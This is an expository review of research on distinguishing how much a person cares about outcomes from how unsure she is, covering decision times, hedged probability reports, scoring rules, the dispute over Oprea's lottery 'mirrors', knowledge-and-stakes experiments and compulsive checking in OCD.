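The stakes of a choice are how much someone loses by choosing wrongly, which is easy to confuse with how much the options are worth. Suppose someone is choosing between prizes worth $10 and $12 to her, and doesn't know which is which. If she chooses wrongly, she loses $2. Adding $100 to both prizes makes her much better off, but she still has only $2 to lose. If the experimenter instead fines her $18 for picking the worse prize, she has $20 to lose, even though the prizes are now worth less to her on average. Enke and colleagues raised the stakes in this sense, because their students got the bonus only for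 a correct answer.

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, found that people chose faster and more accurately between high-value options than between low-value ones. This is inconsistent with the common view that people notice differences less as values rise, so that $11 and $12 seem closer together than $1 and $2. That view predicts slower choices and more errors when all the options are valuable.

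People usually choose faster between more valuable items, but they took longer when they knew in advance that a high-value choice was coming, according to Ohio State University's *People are fast and accurate when making high-value decisions* (2022). In *Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions*, Shevlin, Smith and Hausfeld attribute the usual speed to stronger evidence (a higher drift) for more valuable items. The slowing after a warning looks more like a wider boundary, meaning that people wait for more evidence before choosing. They may assume that a mistake would be serious because the choice is valuable, although that doesn't follow.

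Other researchers doubted the explanation. *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) answers the suggestion that valuable options simply motivate people more. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025) reanalysed 40 datasets, including several of Shevlin's, in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*. They confirmed that people choose faster when the options are more valuable overall, even when the options are equally good. The effect was small, with decision times falling by about 3% for each standard deviation of overall value, and it disappeared when the options were numbers or gambles.

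The effect on accuracy was not consistent across the data sets. In 21 of them, people chose which foods or other items they preferred. More valuable options made people reliably more accurate in five of these sets and reliably less accurate in two. When people picked the brighter of two lights, greater overall brightness made them less accurate. The 2022 result therefore seems to hold for speed, but its claim about accuracy seems too general.

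People tend to decide a little faster when all their options are good. A woman who chooses quickly between two excellent job offers may also have little to lose by picking the worse one. An observer who judges the stakes by the value of the options could easily mistake her speed for carelessness about something important.

### How people read one another's pauses

People infer how much others want something from how long they take to decide, as when a friend pauses for a long time before accepting an invitation. Gates and colleagues tested how closely these inferences match the drift-diffusion model. They showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated how much the chooser preferred her bowl on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (a strong preference). Ratings fell from about 36 for the fastest choices to about 19 for the slowest. About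 a tenth of participants ignored the times and always gave the maximum rating.

Participants could also combine two observations. If someone chose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine, participants tended to predict that she would choose C over B, since C had come closer to beating A. As the model predicts, they were less sure of this than when her choices alone determined the answer.

A harder test was whether people would allow for the chooser's caution. A fast choice suggests a strong preference if the chooser is careful, but may mean very little if the chooser is careless. So the model predicts that observers will pay more attention to speed when they know the chooser is careful. Gates and colleagues tested this with videos, text messages and written descriptions, with about 480 people each time.

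In all three versions, participants inferred stronger preferences from faster choices and from more careful choosers. But there was little sign that speed mattered more to them when the chooser was careful. That effect was weak in the version with text messages, not statistically reliable with videos and absent with written descriptions, perhaps because many participants didn't accept the description of the chooser. In the text-message version, only a quarter of participants reliably identified the careless chooser as careless. Participants may also have used a simpler rule, that someone who takes care over a choice must care about the result. The study provides good evidence that people read speed as strength of preference, but little that they correct for caution in the way the model requires.

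Participants also had an easier task than most observers, because the experimenters told them how careful the chooser was. None of the choosers seemed to lack information about the options, so the study doesn't show whether people can tell someone who doubts the facts from someone who finds the options nearly equal. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) showed in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that observers can learn how someone likes to treat others without seeing what she chose, but their study was also about inferring preferences.

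People read a pause as doubt about the facts when they know what everyone wants. Gates and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Frydman and Krajbich in which players tried to work out which of two things was true. Each player had a private clue and could see what others had guessed. Players were slow when their own clue conflicted with earlier guesses. When the earlier guesses were wrong, players who could see how long the others had taken were more likely to trust their own clues. They could interpret the delay because everyone had the same goal. An observer who knows neither a person's goal nor her information lacks this advantage.

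Bargainers have a reason to disguise their hesitation. Suppose a seller asks $60 for a lamp that is worth $90 to the buyer, and she turns the offer down in the hope of a lower price. She may hesitate because she is giving up a $30 gain for now, and the seller can guess from this that she would pay more. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports experiments in which buyers rejected offers more slowly when they were giving up more. In some conditions, but not others, they manipulated their timing to hide this.

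Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found a similar pattern on eBay, where people took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. This suggests that the link between closeness and delay also holds for choices that take much longer than a few seconds. More experienced sellers decided more quickly and were more willing to accept offers. A buyer may therefore be wrong to conclude from a quick acceptance that she offered too much, because the seller may just be experienced.

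## Experiments on hedged answers and stated confidence

People also hesitate in what they say. Someone who is offered a 90% chance of $25 may say that it is worth only $18 to her, although it would pay $22.50 on average. She may dislike risk, which is a fact about her values. Or she may have found it hard to work out what the gamble was worth to her, and cautiously named a figure nearer the middle of the range from $0 to $25.

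### Doubt and the middle of the scale

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how certain they were about their own decisions. They use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, given what she already knows. In one experiment, 500 people recruited online put prices on gambles that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. After each price, they said how certain they were that the gamble was worth within 50 cents of that price to them. In 83% of cases they were less than fully certain.

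People who had more doubt gave prices closer to the middle. The table applies Enke and Graeber's fitted line to a $20 prize.

| Chance of winning $20 | Average payout | Price if fully certain | Price if 50% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.24 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.08 | $13.56 |

An observer who ignored the doubt would conclude that the less certain people were fonder of risk when the chance of winning was small and more averse to it when the chance was large. Enke and Graeber suggest instead that everyone starts from a default answer and moves towards the best one as she thinks:

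answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default.

Here λ falls as the problem gets harder for her. The default that best fitted the prices was about 40% of the prize. (The figures in the table are averages. The median price from people with no doubt was close to the average payout.)

Stated probabilities followed the same pattern. When 500 other people judged which of two bags some coloured balls had come from, those with more doubt gave answers closer to 50%. So did people who were unsure of their stock market forecasts. *Cognitive uncertainty*, an earlier summary by Enke and Graeber for general readers, gives an example from 2011, when intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the chance of Osama bin Laden being in a certain compound was between 30% and 95%. Obama called it a flip of the coin, which Enke and Graeber take to mean "I don't know".

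These correlations could arise if people who dislike thinking about gambles also have unusual tastes for risk. Enke and Graeber therefore made some of the gambles harder to understand without changing them, for example by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%. People's stated doubt rose by 45%, and their prices moved further towards the middle. Tastes for risk can't explain this shift, because the gambles were the same.

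Asking participants how certain they are does not show why they are unsure. A participant may have had trouble combining the prize with the probability, or may not have known how much she minds risk. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their measure combines these causes, so it can't separate epistemic difficulty from value uncertainty.

Stated doubt seems to measure something real. When people priced the same gamble twice, their two statements of doubt correlated at 0.70, and the more doubt they expressed, the more their prices tended to change (a correlation of 0.27). But people who took longer over the whole study did not report noticeably more doubt. Total time is a crude measure, since it includes reading the instructions, but an observer shouldn't assume that slower people are also the ones who hedge.

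### Gambles without the risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) removed the risk from lotteries while keeping the difficulty of valuing them. He showed 184 people sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box picked at random, so this set gave them a 90% chance of $25. In what Oprea calls the mirror version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Each participant priced both versions by choosing between the boxes and a series of sure amounts.

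Someone who understands the mirror should value it at $22.50, however she feels about risk. Yet people priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. They overvalued lotteries with a small chance of a gain and undervalued those with a large chance, and they made the same errors with the equivalent mirrors. With losses, the errors were reversed. Overall, this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

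Participants also appeared to mind losses more than they enjoyed gains. Offered even odds of losing $10 or winning a larger sum, they typically wanted the possible win to be between 1.5 and 2 times the possible loss. In the mirror, 50 boxes with −$10 and 50 boxes with $14 pay $2 for certain, so anyone who turns them down gives up $2. People still turned them down, and this apparent dislike of losses was 80% as strong as in lotteries.

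People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payout (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came purely from a taste for risk, people should show it only in lotteries, but just 14% of participants did. It was stronger among people who decided quickly, so an answer that looks cautious may be hasty. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so Oprea suspected that people were avoiding the effort of thinking the question through, and that arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When 113 students did the experiment for five times the pay, the pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the dislike of losses was 54% as strong.

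### The dispute over Oprea's experiment

The pattern is the main evidence for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's influential 1979 account of how people choose under risk, so Oprea's result soon attracted criticism. In a working paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the design confused people. Before the experiment, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. The other 25% mostly priced mirrors correctly but priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

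Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent prices, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. The figure was about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can produce the whole pattern. Someone who names a price between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average, so she will seem to overvalue a 10% chance by $10 and undervalue a 90% chance by $10. She will do the same with mirrors, which would also explain why errors in the two versions are correlated.

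A simple choice between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25 avoids this problem, because random answers split evenly between the two options. Simonsohn describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, another critic, in which people treated lotteries quite differently from mirrors. But Oprea cites one by Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically, so the evidence from simple choices is mixed.

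Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each mistake before going on and made far fewer mistakes by the end. He also objects to the critics' use of medians. Among people who made no mistakes in training, the average price of a mirror in every task was still wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of all the wrong prices erred in that direction.

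Both sides can be right about these figures. If six people in ten price a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median will be correct even though the average is wrong. But the direction of the errors is weak evidence, because someone pricing a $2.50 mirror on a scale up to $25 has much more room to go too high than too low.

In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea points out that mirrors were designed to measure this kind of careless or simplified answering. This is a good point for anyone inferring preferences, because a price named without thought is no evidence of a taste for risk, whatever the cause. But it doesn't settle how common such prices are in other experiments, and on that question the critics have the stronger case, because Oprea's participants contradicted themselves several times as often as people in earlier studies.

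Mirrors may also leave out one source of difficulty in pricing lotteries. Once someone sees that a mirror pays an average, she only has to calculate it. To price a lottery, she must also decide how much she dislikes risk, and Oprea notes that telling her the average payout would not help her decide. The participants who priced mirrors correctly and lotteries cautiously may have disliked risk or been unsure how much they disliked it.

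Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called the pattern irrational, and based it on general principles of perception that also apply without risk. Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for what matters to a person's welfare and Wakker uses for whatever her choices reveal. On both views, an observer who wants to know what she values should correct her prices for distortions rather than treat them as a direct measure.

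### Paying people to say what they believe

An observer could also ask someone for her beliefs and combine her answer with her choices, as with the emergency-room doctor's written estimates of risk. This works only if she answers honestly. Researchers often pay people for accurate estimates to give them a reason to think and be truthful, but the payment can itself make them hedge.

A common method is the quadratic scoring rule. If someone reports a probability r for an event, she might receive

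$100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if it happens

$100 × (1 − r²) if it does not.

Suppose she believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%. The last column of the table shows the sure payment that would be worth as much to her as each report, if she is risk-averse and values money by its square root. This means $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25.

| Report | Paid if it rains | Paid if it stays dry | Average | Worth to her |
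|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100.00 | $0.00 | $80.00 | $64.00 |
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | $81.69 |
| 74% | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | $82.27 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |

The average payment falls by $100 times the square of the gap between her report and her belief, so someone who cares only about the average should report what she believes. A risk-averse person who believes 80% does best by reporting 74%. This costs her 36 cents on average, but she gets $9.24 more if it stays dry. An observer who sees the 74% can't tell whether she is risk-averse and believes 80%, or indifferent to risk and believes 74%. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits Winkler and Murphy with showing in 1970 that, under this rule, risk-averse people spread their stated probabilities too evenly and risk-seeking people make them too extreme.

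Values can also affect a stated probability when the payments are tiny. Kadane and Winkler showed in 1988 that state-dependent utility matters even in a question that seems to be only about belief, because the best answer depends on what else the person stands to gain or lose from the event. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) repeats the argument. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 20% chance of drought, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a drought because she would be short of money. She should give drought a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and no drought a weight of 0.8, and report 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%. If a seller of irrigation pumps has the same belief, but a dollar is worth half as much to him in a drought because business is booming, he should report 11%.

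Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a way to remove the first problem. Their rule offers a fixed prize, and the person's accuracy affects only her chance of winning it. A computer picks a random number, and she wins if her squared error is smaller. In the rain example, reporting 80% would give her a 96% chance of winning $100 if it rained and a 36% chance if it stayed dry, or 84% overall. Reporting 74% would lower her overall chance to 83.64%. Because the prize is fixed, she should want the higher chance however much she dislikes risk. The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, also reports experiments in which the rule brought people's answers closer to the true probabilities.

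The rule doesn't help with the farmer, for whom the prize itself is worth more in a drought. She should still report 33%.

It also works less well in practice than in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people reported less truthfully when they had information about the incentives. When people chose among the chances of winning that the rule offers, without being asked about their beliefs, most did not pick the best one for them. Their errors leaned towards the middle. In an earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), error rates were above 40% when the incentives were fully explained, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

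The rain example suggests why reports lean towards the middle. Reporting 74% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only 0.36 percentage points, but raises the chance on a dry day from 36% to about 45%. Someone who looks at the two outcomes separately could easily see this as a good trade. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the lean using the original data.

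Danz and colleagues got the most truthful answers when they withheld the numbers behind the incentives. Enke and Graeber cite related work by the same group as one reason for not paying people to state their doubt accurately. Asking without paying may often be good enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes how Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment schemes with unpaid questions. The more elaborate schemes did not always produce better data.

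### Money at stake and stated confidence

All these problems concern how people turn a belief into an answer, but stakes may also affect how confident people feel. *Two sides of the same coin* (Lebreton, Langdon, Slieker and colleagues, 2018) tested this by asking people which of two striped patches had the stronger contrast. According to *Money can influence overconfidence in decision making*, from Australia's Science Channel, participants learned what was at stake only after they had chosen a patch. The stake was either nothing or a gain or loss of 10 cents, €1 or €2. They then stated the probability that they had chosen correctly.

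The prospect of a gain raised the confidence participants stated, and the prospect of a loss lowered it. Having money at stake also made their confidence more accurate in some respects. This is a strong test because the order of events kept the money from affecting how carefully they looked at the patches or which one they chose. It doesn't show whether the money changed what they believed or only what they said. In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues describe the same effect of gains and losses and study how reward signals in the brain interfere with confidence signals.

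A nurse who dreads giving a child the wrong dose may say she is less sure of her count than she would if nothing depended on it. If she counts again, an observer who believes her will attribute the recount to doubt and underestimate how much she fears harm. Her stated confidence was supposed to separate the stakes from the doubt, but the stakes have lowered it.

Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024) report in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* that incentives distorted confidence less when participants had made no choice. An observer might therefore learn more by asking the nurse how often doses on her ward are wrong than by asking how sure she is of this one. He could also ask before she knows what the dose is for, so that the stakes can't affect her answer.

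### When a stated belief is good enough

How much hedging matters depends on the probability being reported. Suppose people's answers move 5% of the way from what they believe towards one half. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 40% chance of a heart attack, and is just willing to treat him, will write 40.5%. Her answer implies that c, the weight she gives a false alarm, is 0.405 instead of 0.4, which is a very small error.

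The nurse's $5 recount, with errors at one in a thousand, implied that she minded a wrong dose at least as much as losing $5,000. If she hedges as much as the doctor, she will say that 2.6% of doses are wrong, and the observer will conclude only that she minds a wrong dose at least as much as losing $193. Enke and Graeber found that people had less doubt about probabilities near 0 or 100%, so the nurse may hedge less than the doctor. But her answer would be useful only if she hedged very little, and people are often most careful about rare disasters.

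The observer could try to correct for hedging by asking her about events whose probabilities he knows, seeing how far her answers lean towards the middle, and adjusting her other answers accordingly. He should choose questions similar to the one he cares about, because someone who hedges about coloured balls may be quite definite about doses. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, people's doubt about the stock market correlated at only 0.19 with their average doubt about gambles and at 0.35 with their doubt about the bags of balls.

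The order of a person's answers is safer to rely on than the numbers. Hedging moves high and low probabilities closer together, but if she hedges about equally each time, the one she thinks is higher will still come out higher. Sometimes the observer needs only the order, as with the nurse who kept counting after the scanner arrived. He could not tell from her choices whether she hated skipping steps or distrusted the machine. If she says that errors are now much rarer, distrust is an unlikely explanation, even if her estimates for before and after the scanner are both far too high. He should ask her before telling her that the answer may decide whether the second count stays.

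## Studies of double-checking

A person who checks her work a second time may not yet know that it is right, or she may know but think that a mistake would be too serious to rely on one look. Philosophers have run experiments to see which description people find natural. Clinical psychologists have a similar question about patients who repeatedly check the stove before they can leave the house.

### How many times must a student proofread?

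In 2012 the philosopher Pinillos published an experiment about Peter, a student who can proofread an English paper before handing it in. In one version typos hardly matter, and in the other a single typo will cost him his scholarship. Participants said how many times Peter has to proofread before he knows that there are no typos. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median answer was 2 when typos hardly mattered and 5 when the scholarship was at stake.

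Some philosophers think that stakes change what counts as knowing. On their view, if Peter has read the paper twice, he may know that it has no typos when little depends on it, but not when his scholarship depends on it, even with the same evidence. Others think that he knows in both cases and that the stakes affect only how much checking is wise.

The rule for when a check is worth its cost can produce answers like these by itself. Suppose the chance of a typo is 8% at first, and each reading halves it and costs Peter $2 of his time. If a typo would be as bad for him as losing $160, he should read the paper twice, since a third reading would save him only $1.60 on average. If it would be as bad as losing $1,280, he should read it five times. But he should also read it five times with only $160 at stake if the chance of a typo starts at 64%. Doubling either the stakes or the doubt adds just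 one reading, so the number of readings is a crude measure of both.

Critics suggested that the stakes had affected what people thought Peter believed. A worried Peter may take longer to make up his mind, and he can't know something he doesn't yet believe. *New “evidence seeking” study supports folk sensitivity to stakes* (2010), a blog post, describes a follow-up in which 78 people read that Peter already believed, correctly, that there were no typos. The median answers were 2 and 3, and the averages 2.44 and 3.62. The stakes still mattered, but less than before. According to the post, the critics may have been partly right, though people may also have thought that a paper without typos needs less checking.

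The words "has to" are a bigger problem, because people were probably saying how often Peter ought to proofread. Rose and colleagues cite experiments by Buckwalter and Schaffer in which the effect remained when "believes", "guesses" or "hopes" replaced "knows", yet Peter can hope that his paper has no typos without reading it at all. Buckwalter and Schaffer review the evidence up to 2015 in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015) and conclude that, other things being equal, stakes make no difference to whether people say that someone knows.

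### Asking whether someone knows

Rose and colleagues asked 4,504 people in 16 countries a direct question about a story. Bob wants to deposit some money but sees a long queue at the bank. He tells his wife he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version the deposit can wait, and in the other a very important cheque will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday.

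Among the 3,530 people who correctly said how much the deposit mattered, 85% agreed with the statement that Bob knew in the case where little was at stake, and 82% agreed in the case where a lot was. Asked more strictly whether Bob knew or only thought he knew, 63% chose "knows" in the low-stakes case and 58% in the high-stakes case. With so many participants these differences are statistically reliable, but they are very small.

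Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, asked both kinds of question about the same stories. In one, a researcher called Elaine makes a vaccine by following a checklist. Depending on the version, a mistake will give one volunteer mild cold symptoms or kill one, 15 or 100 volunteers. The stakes did not reliably affect whether people agreed that Elaine knew she was making the vaccine correctly. But when other participants said how many times she needed to consult the checklist before she knew, their numbers rose with the stakes, levelling off at 15 deaths. Francis and Beaman, in *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions*, describe the same pattern in the wider literature, where stakes reliably affect answers about how much evidence someone needs but not answers to direct questions about whether someone knows.

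Francis and colleagues also have a reply to the objection about "has to". Some of their participants said how many times Elaine *can* consult the checklist and still not know, which is not a question about what she ought to do. In five of the six stories, these answers also rose with the stakes. However, 22% of the answers to this version were that she could never know, compared with 2% for the usual version. If changing the wording has such a large effect, people probably don't have in mind a definite amount of evidence that knowledge requires.

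The best evidence for an effect of stakes comes from a design by Dinges and Zakkou, which Shurakov (2025) describes and repeats in *The Stakes Effect*. Participants imagine claiming to know something, such as that the bank will be open. They then learn that more depends on being right than they thought, get evidence against the claim, or hear nothing relevant. Finally, they say whether they stand by the claim. The table shows how many withdrew it in the original experiments.

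| What participants learned | Bank story | Typo story |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| More is at stake | 48% | 24% |
| Evidence against the claim | 96.1% | 58% |

Shurakov found the effect again among 600 people, including when they had said that a colleague knew the bank would be open. But a person may withdraw "I know" without thinking that the claim was false. She may just be hedging, because she doesn't want anyone to rely on her word now that so much depends on it. Hedging would also explain why stakes matter so little when people judge Bob's claim from outside and have no decision to make. On balance, the experiments suggest that stakes mainly change how much checking and caution people think is wise.

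### Checking what one already knows

Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can rationally double-check something she knows. If she is right, an observer can't conclude from a check that the person doesn't know. Her opponents include Hawthorne and Stanley, who see some merit in the idea that a person who knows she turned off the coffee pot should not go back to look.

Woodard gives several reasons for checking that don't require ignorance. A woman who knows she locked her door may want to be certain. Sam remembers packing hot sauce on Monday for a Saturday trip and is 90% confident that he did. He checks his bag on Thursday so that he won't feel the need to check later, when his memory will be less vivid. Scientists who know that a structure exists in blood platelets look for it again with a different kind of microscope, because the new method is open to different errors.

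People sometimes check things they don't doubt. In another of Woodard's examples, Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets, but she looks up the confirmation so that she can forward it to an anxious friend. She does the same thing as someone who thinks she bought the tickets and wants to make sure. Her search reflects her friend's uncertainty, and an observer who took it as a sign of Eliza's own would be mistaken.

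Checks that take almost no effort are also hard to interpret. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that knowledge is lost when the odds are long, which can happen even when the stakes are low, and often when checking first would be trivial. Whether someone should check likewise depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the cost of checking. Someone who could lose $1 and can check with a glance, at a cost to her of one cent, should check if the chance of error is above 1%. The same is true of someone who could lose $1,000 and would have to spend $10 to check.

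### Responsibility and memory in compulsive checking

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts, feel driven to repeat certain acts, or both. Harkin and Kessler, in *How checking breeds doubt*, cite a finding that 81% of patients have checking compulsions. Psychologists disagree about whether these patients check because of how they think about harm or because of how well they remember.

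Rachman (2002), in *A cognitive theory of compulsive checking*, proposes that people check compulsively when they believe they have a special responsibility to prevent harm, mainly to others, and aren't sure that the threat has gone. How long and how intensely they check depends on three "multipliers":

checking ∝ responsibility × probability of harm × seriousness of harm.

This is close to the rule for when a check is worthwhile but adds responsibility as a factor, so an observer would have the same trouble telling a patient's beliefs from her values.

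Responsibility makes this distinction harder to draw because it can involve a belief or a value. Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder*, describes it as the idea that what a person does, or chooses not to do, can result in harm. This belief about cause and effect may be false. But a person may also mind a fire more if it is her own fault than if the wiring caused it, because of what she values.

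On the rival account, patients check because their memory is poor. Someone who can't remember turning off the gas would be sensible to go back, even if she feels no more responsible than anyone else. In a variant, her memory works normally but she doesn't trust it.

Researchers have tested the role of responsibility by changing how responsible people feel. *Are Responsibility Beliefs* (2015) describes a 1997 experiment by Shafran in which people with various obsessive-compulsive symptoms faced something that made them anxious, with the experimenter either present or absent. Those in the high-responsibility condition had a stronger urge to make the situation safe. They also thought harm was more likely, although the experimenter had meant to change only how responsible they felt. The factors are separate in Rachman's formula, but in practice a change in one may change another. If an observer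 asked these patients how likely harm was, their answers would therefore already reflect their sense of responsibility, much as the stated confidence discussed in the last section changed when money was at stake.

A later experiment, summarised by the National Elf Service, varied all three of Rachman's factors, which are the probability of harm, its seriousness and the person's responsibility for it. People with and without OCD checked stoves and lamps, some working and some not. Both groups spent longer on the stove than on the lamps, and longer on things that worked. People with OCD checked for longer overall, and the gap was especially large when harm was both serious and likely, as one would expect if the factors multiply. But responsibility had no overall effect on how long people checked. The experiment supports Rachman on probability and seriousness but not on responsibility, the factor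 that distinguishes his theory from an account of ordinary prudence.

### Checking as a cause of doubt

In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt found that checking can itself make people distrust their memory. They explain that repeated checking makes an object, such as a stove, more familiar, and that people then attend to what they are doing in general terms and take in less of what they see. Their memories of the check become less vivid and detailed, so they trust those memories less.

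They tested this in two experiments, with 39 and 40 healthy participants, using an animated gas stove on a computer. Some participants checked the stove repeatedly, while a comparison group did the same with virtual light bulbs. Both groups remembered their last check of the stove about equally accurately, but those who had checked it repeatedly had less vivid memories of that last check and were less confident in them.

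The main result has held up well. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, had 50 students check either a real stove or a kitchen tap, and again found that repeated checking lowered confidence. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2019), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, combined 28 experiments involving 1,662 participants and found that repeated checking greatly reduced confidence in memory.

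Repeated checking may sometimes make memory less accurate too. In *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), 113 people repeatedly checked or simply used a virtual stove or light bulb. They became less confident in their memories, which also became less accurate, so some of their distrust was justified. Repeated use alone also led to distrust, so repetition itself may be the cause. This fits van den Hout and Kindt's explanation, which begins with familiarity.

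The doubt seems to be specific to memory. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*, tested 70 healthy people and found that they still trusted their attention and senses. A person affected in this way could be sure that the gas was off while she was looking at the knob, but become unsure once she had to rely on memory alone.

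Rachman also thinks that checking keeps itself going. In his theory, it lowers confidence in memory and, paradoxically, makes people feel more responsible and think harm more likely. The stove experiments support the part about memory, but the researchers decided how much people checked. The experiments therefore didn't test whether lower confidence makpeople check more when they are free to choose, which the theory also requires. That effect is plausible, but Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues, in *Check, check, double check*, present the cycle as a suggested explanation of how OCD develops and persists.

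If checking does lead to more checking in this way, the number of checks is a poor measure of how uncertain a person was to begin with. Suppose two people leave home thinking there is a 0.2% chance that they left the gas on. For each, a fire would be as bad as losing $10,000 and the time needed to go back is worth $15, so they both go back to avoid an expected loss of $20. One remembers the check clearly, puts the chance of a fire at 0.01% and leaves. The other doesn't trust her memory, and by the time she reaches the gate her doubt is back at 0.2%, so she goes back again. Like the simulated agent that went to the light to find out where it was, she goes back for information, but she soon stops trusting what she learned.

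If she gives up after ten checks, an observer might assume that each check halved her doubt, as each reading did for Peter. He would then conclude that her doubt multiplied by her stakes had been about 500 times the other person's, when the two products were equal. Her decision to make the first check is better evidence of what she thought beforehand, though that too may reflect distrust left over from previous days.

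The same effect makes it harder to rely on what people say about their own doubts. A nurse who has counted every dose twice for ten years may sincerely report that she never feels sure after one count. The routine could have caused this, so her report would not show that she doubted her counting when she started.

### Distrust that looks like caution

Computational models of how much evidence people gather before deciding could lead to a similar mistake. In the ordinary drift-diffusion model, a person keeps all the evidence she collects. If she forgets or discounts earlier evidence, her running total decays towards zero, and she has to gather more to reach the same decision boundary.

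The person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2 was right 88% of the time after an average of 3.05 units of time. If her evidence fades, losing half its weight every 1.4 units, she takes about 5.5 units on average and is right about 93% of the time, because a total that keeps shrinking rarely reaches the wrong boundary by chance. An observer who fits the ordinary model to her choices and times will estimate a drift of 0.46 and a boundary of 2.9, and will conclude that she demands almost 50% more evidence than she does.

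A patient who distrusts her memory could look like one who is unusually afraid of making a mistake. Both decide slowly and accurately, so the usual method for telling caution from weak evidence would point to caution in both cases.

Having her photograph the stove knobs before she leaves could help to separate the two. If she has been going back because she distrusts her memory, she can look at the photograph on the bus and should have less need to return. But if she remembers the knobs clearly and fears that the gas might leak even when they are off, she would learn nothing new from the photograph.

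## Field studies of judges, doctors and athletes

A doctor who orders one more test is double-checking, and a judge who jails a defendant until trial may be acting out of caution. Either may have misjudged the risk, or may care more than colleagues do about one kind of mistake. Courts and hospitals keep records of hundreds of thousands of such decisions, and the stakes are far higher than in any laboratory task. Economists have used these records to try to separate poor prediction from unusual values.

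The records show outcomes only for some cases. A defendant in jail can't fail to appear in court, so nobody finds out whether he would have. If 10% of the defendants a judge releases fail to appear, she may be good at spotting and jailing the people who would have failed, or she may be jailing people at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it also affects evaluations of AI systems for such decisions, because the data come from the human decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

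The records also leave out much of what the judge cares about and knows. She may release a high-risk defendant because nobody else can look after his children, or because something he said in the courtroom convinced her that he would return to court. In either case, an economist who sees only his file and her decision could wrongly conclude that she had predicted badly.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

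Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared its choices with those of judges in New York City. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing more people than others.

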